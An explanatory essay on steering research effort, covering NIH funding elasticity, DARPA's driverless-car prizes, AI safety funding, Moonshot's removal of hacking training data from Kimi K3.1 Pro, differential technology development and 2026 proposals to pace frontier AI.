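The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a shift of this size qualitatively small. The figures imply usual funding of about $330,000 a year. If a second shift of the same size also required four times as much funding, the total would exceed $5 million a year, though nobody has shown that the pattern continues that far.

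Similarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity in the top percentile had roughly 100 times the effect of similarity at the 80th. Small incentives are therefore unlikely to work. Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* objects that one NIH grant for changing fields offers $40,000 to people who often run million-dollar portfolios.

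Targeted funding can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. In the published version, Myers found that the funding invitations seemed to attract more productive scientists, and that this may more than cover the extra cost.

The dollar figure probably doesn't transfer to AI, but the general lesson partly does. Switching topics should be cheaper in AI, because researchers in language, vision and robotics now share many methods and don't need a new wet laboratory to switch. Students can also choose a new topic before they have much to lose, and the NIH estimate provides little information about them. But an academic funder in AI has to compete with company salaries and may have to pay for a lot of compute.

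The larger difference is who decides what researchers work on. Myers (2016) points out in *The Direction of Biomedical Science* that policymakers usually can't assign academics to topics and have to change their incentives instead. A company can reassign its researchers, as OpenAI did when it closed its robotics team. They may resign or do the new work badly, but the company doesn't have to quadruple their budgets to get them to switch. Myers's estimate is therefore more useful for judging government grants to universities than for judging decisions at the companies that train the largest models.

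### Prizes for driverless vehicles

DARPA ran three public contests to attract researchers to driverless vehicles with prizes instead of grants. Congress had set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015.

| Contest | Course | First prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | The best vehicle covered about 7 miles |
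| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | Five vehicles finished |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles in a mock city, with traffic | $2 million | Six vehicles finished |

Computers can't have improved enough in 19 months to explain the jump from 7 miles to 132. A much better explanation is that the teams kept testing and rebuilding their vehicles between the contests. They had also had little time to prepare for the first contest, so the 2004 result makes the starting point look worse than it was. Carnegie Mellon, whose vehicles came second and third in 2005 and first in 2007, had worked on self-driving since the 1980s with DARPA's support. The prizes therefore attracted new effort to a problem on which earlier grants had already trained people.

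The contests also created a community that continued after they ended. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the self-driving project it started in 2009, and most vehicles that finished in 2007 used a laser scanner whose inventor had entered the first contest. But Google's sister company Waymo didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and the army missed its 2015 goal by a wide margin. DARPA probably brought driverless cars forward by several years for a few million dollars in prizes, but it had much less influence over who benefited.

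### Paying for safety research

Philanthropists, and later companies and governments, have tried to move researchers into AI safety, which is work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which ran the 2022 survey of researchers, estimated that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI papers between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety papers published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but AI research as a whole was also growing fast. The estimate is now old, depends on what counts as safety, and leaves out companies' unpublished research.

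Safety funding has had an effect despite its small share. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The method made models more helpful and less offensive. It also made them much easier to sell, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Money meant for safety therefore probably sped up the commercial boom too, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

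Companies can redirect far more resources than philanthropists, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The company dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised compute.

### Removing a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

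The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried the opposite, removing training material to hold back a capability. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software as its later training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

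Moonshot then tested models trained with and without this material. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, and succeeded if it could make the target run code of its choosing. The model trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model, trained without it, solved 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

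The removal cancelled 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, or about a sixth. That slightly understates the effect, because scores near 100 per cent have little room to differ. The odds of success fell by more than half, from about 9.5:1 to about 4.3:1. They had been 1:2 for Kimi K3, so most of the improvement remained. The remainder presumably came from general training in programming, since finding and repairing bugs requires many of the skills an attacker needs. The removal may also have missed some security material.

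Government testers found a similarly large improvement over the earlier model. In a joint British and American assessment in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute later found that the released K3.1 Pro was about as capable as a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In July the institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. That gap has broadly held, so the removal did not leave Kimi unusually far behind.

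Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of not letting its open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It may well have succeeded, because better closed models already existed. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on security tasks again, so curbing its hacking ability makes misuse somewhat more expensive without preventing it.

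### Protective technologies first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle for this kind of steering, now usually called differential technology development. The premise is that people will probably invent most technologies eventually, and the aim is to change the order so that protective ones arrive before the dangers they protect against. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues wrote that a protective technology can make a risky one safer, defend against its misuse, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal.

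The order in which capabilities arrive matters because a defence that arrives a year late leaves a year of exposure. Suppose a dangerous capability is three and a half years away and a reliable defence is four. If 2 per cent of researchers work on defence, moving another 2 per cent to it doubles their number. With an elasticity of 0.4, roughly what the AI Impacts survey implied for researcher effort, the work goes about 32 per cent faster and the defence arrives in about three years, before the dangerous capability. The rest of the field slows by less than 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.1, the low end of the Forethought interviews, the defence takes 3.7 years and arrives too late.

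Those elasticities describe AI progress in general. Safety research may respond differently, because a small field may have plenty of easy problems left or may lack people who can supervise newcomers. Still, the example shows why redirecting effort is attractive when protective work is a tiny share of the total, since a large proportional increase takes almost nothing from the rest of the field. It also shows that moving people without giving them chips may not help enough if compute is the main constraint.

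### Objections

General models make steering harder, because work on one capability tends to improve others. Kimi kept its hacking skill despite losing much of its security training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback improved products as well as safety. This is a serious obstacle to steering skills that are close to programming, but less so for skills that depend on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training small models. The models did much worse on questions about such threats, even after considerable further training on the subject, but kept their unrelated abilities. Similarly, general models have been slow to catch up with a specialised system for protein structures. A developer can probably withhold a skill more easily if it comes from a small, identifiable body of data.

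Rivals can also fill the gap one developer leaves. In Moonshot's own results, a competing open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the hacking test, more than the trimmed Kimi. Rivals may not have to do the research themselves. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If capabilities spread this way, a company that neglects one delays it only until somebody else publishes or sells it.

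Copying can also help efforts to steer technology. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues extended their model to two groups of countries and found that regulation in one group alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster, if clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes. The other group can then adopt the cleaner technology because it has become better value. A safer AI method could spread in the same way if it is also cheaper or more reliable. This is unlikely to work for hacking tools, since criminals have no reason to replace them with defensive software. Delaying those tools by a few months still has some value, because software companies can use the time to repair flaws.

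Funders may choose badly. Strategic Computing and Japan's Fifth Generation project both backed rule-based AI shortly before it fell out of favour. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* cites reviews of many failed government attempts to pick winners, and evidence that recent Chinese industrial policy has not raised companies' productivity. It also cites research on US defence contracts in which open-ended calls for ideas produced more successful innovations than traditional contracts with a fixed specification.

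Acemoglu therefore prefers policies that correct a measurable harm and leave the choice of method to the market. A carbon tax, for example, doesn't require officials to know whether wind or solar power will win. Legal liability could work similarly for AI by making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. But a carbon tax works because people can measure emissions, whereas nobody has an agreed price for the risk that an AI system will help cause a catastrophe. When the harm is that uncertain, funders may do best to support several protective approaches and to pay for results, as DARPA's prizes did.

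### Which levers remain?

A few companies now hold most of the compute for the largest training runs, so governments and charities can't steer AI by paying for research as ARPA did in the 1960s. They can still influence what those companies find worth doing. The cheapest way is probably to make a neglected problem easy to train on, as public databases did for protein structures and the mathlib library did for formal proofs. A good dataset, benchmark or automatic checker for a protective task might attract far more company effort than the same money could buy in salaries. This would help least with tasks that computers can't grade, such as judging whether a safety argument is sound.

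Governments can also regulate AI. Draft Chinese export controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws. Such rules affect who gets a capability more than whether anyone develops it. AI's direction depends most on how companies divide their own staff, chips and AI agents, and the public has the least control over those decisions.

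Several proposals from 2026 concern the pace of AI development instead. In July, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The document had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later 1,171. The signatories argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

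In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the signatories, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian ones. He rejects a general pause, but his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems building their successors. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next. If a new generation normally took six months, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 40 per cent at most, and by less if the company did other useful research in the meantime.

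These proposals about pace are meant to achieve differential technology development. Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and wants developers to spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models they had then. If that is right, safety research can't simply run far ahead of capabilities, and slowing capabilities may do more to change the order of arrival than hiring safety researchers earlier would have. But if companies spent the extra months on their products instead, the dangerous capability and the defence would both come later, in the same order.

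Critics doubt that AI companies should set the pace of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's lead gives it more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this influence does not justify the acceleration if even the best company's practices are inadequate. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

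Any such agreement would need outsiders who can see how companies use their compute. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need whole data centres, but enforcing a limit on AI-run research also requires knowing what thousands of smaller experiments are for. Amodei's plan therefore starts with evaluators who have the same access as employees. These evaluators could also check promises about the direction of research, such as a fixed share of compute for safety. OpenAI's team had no independent way to enforce such a promise in 2023.
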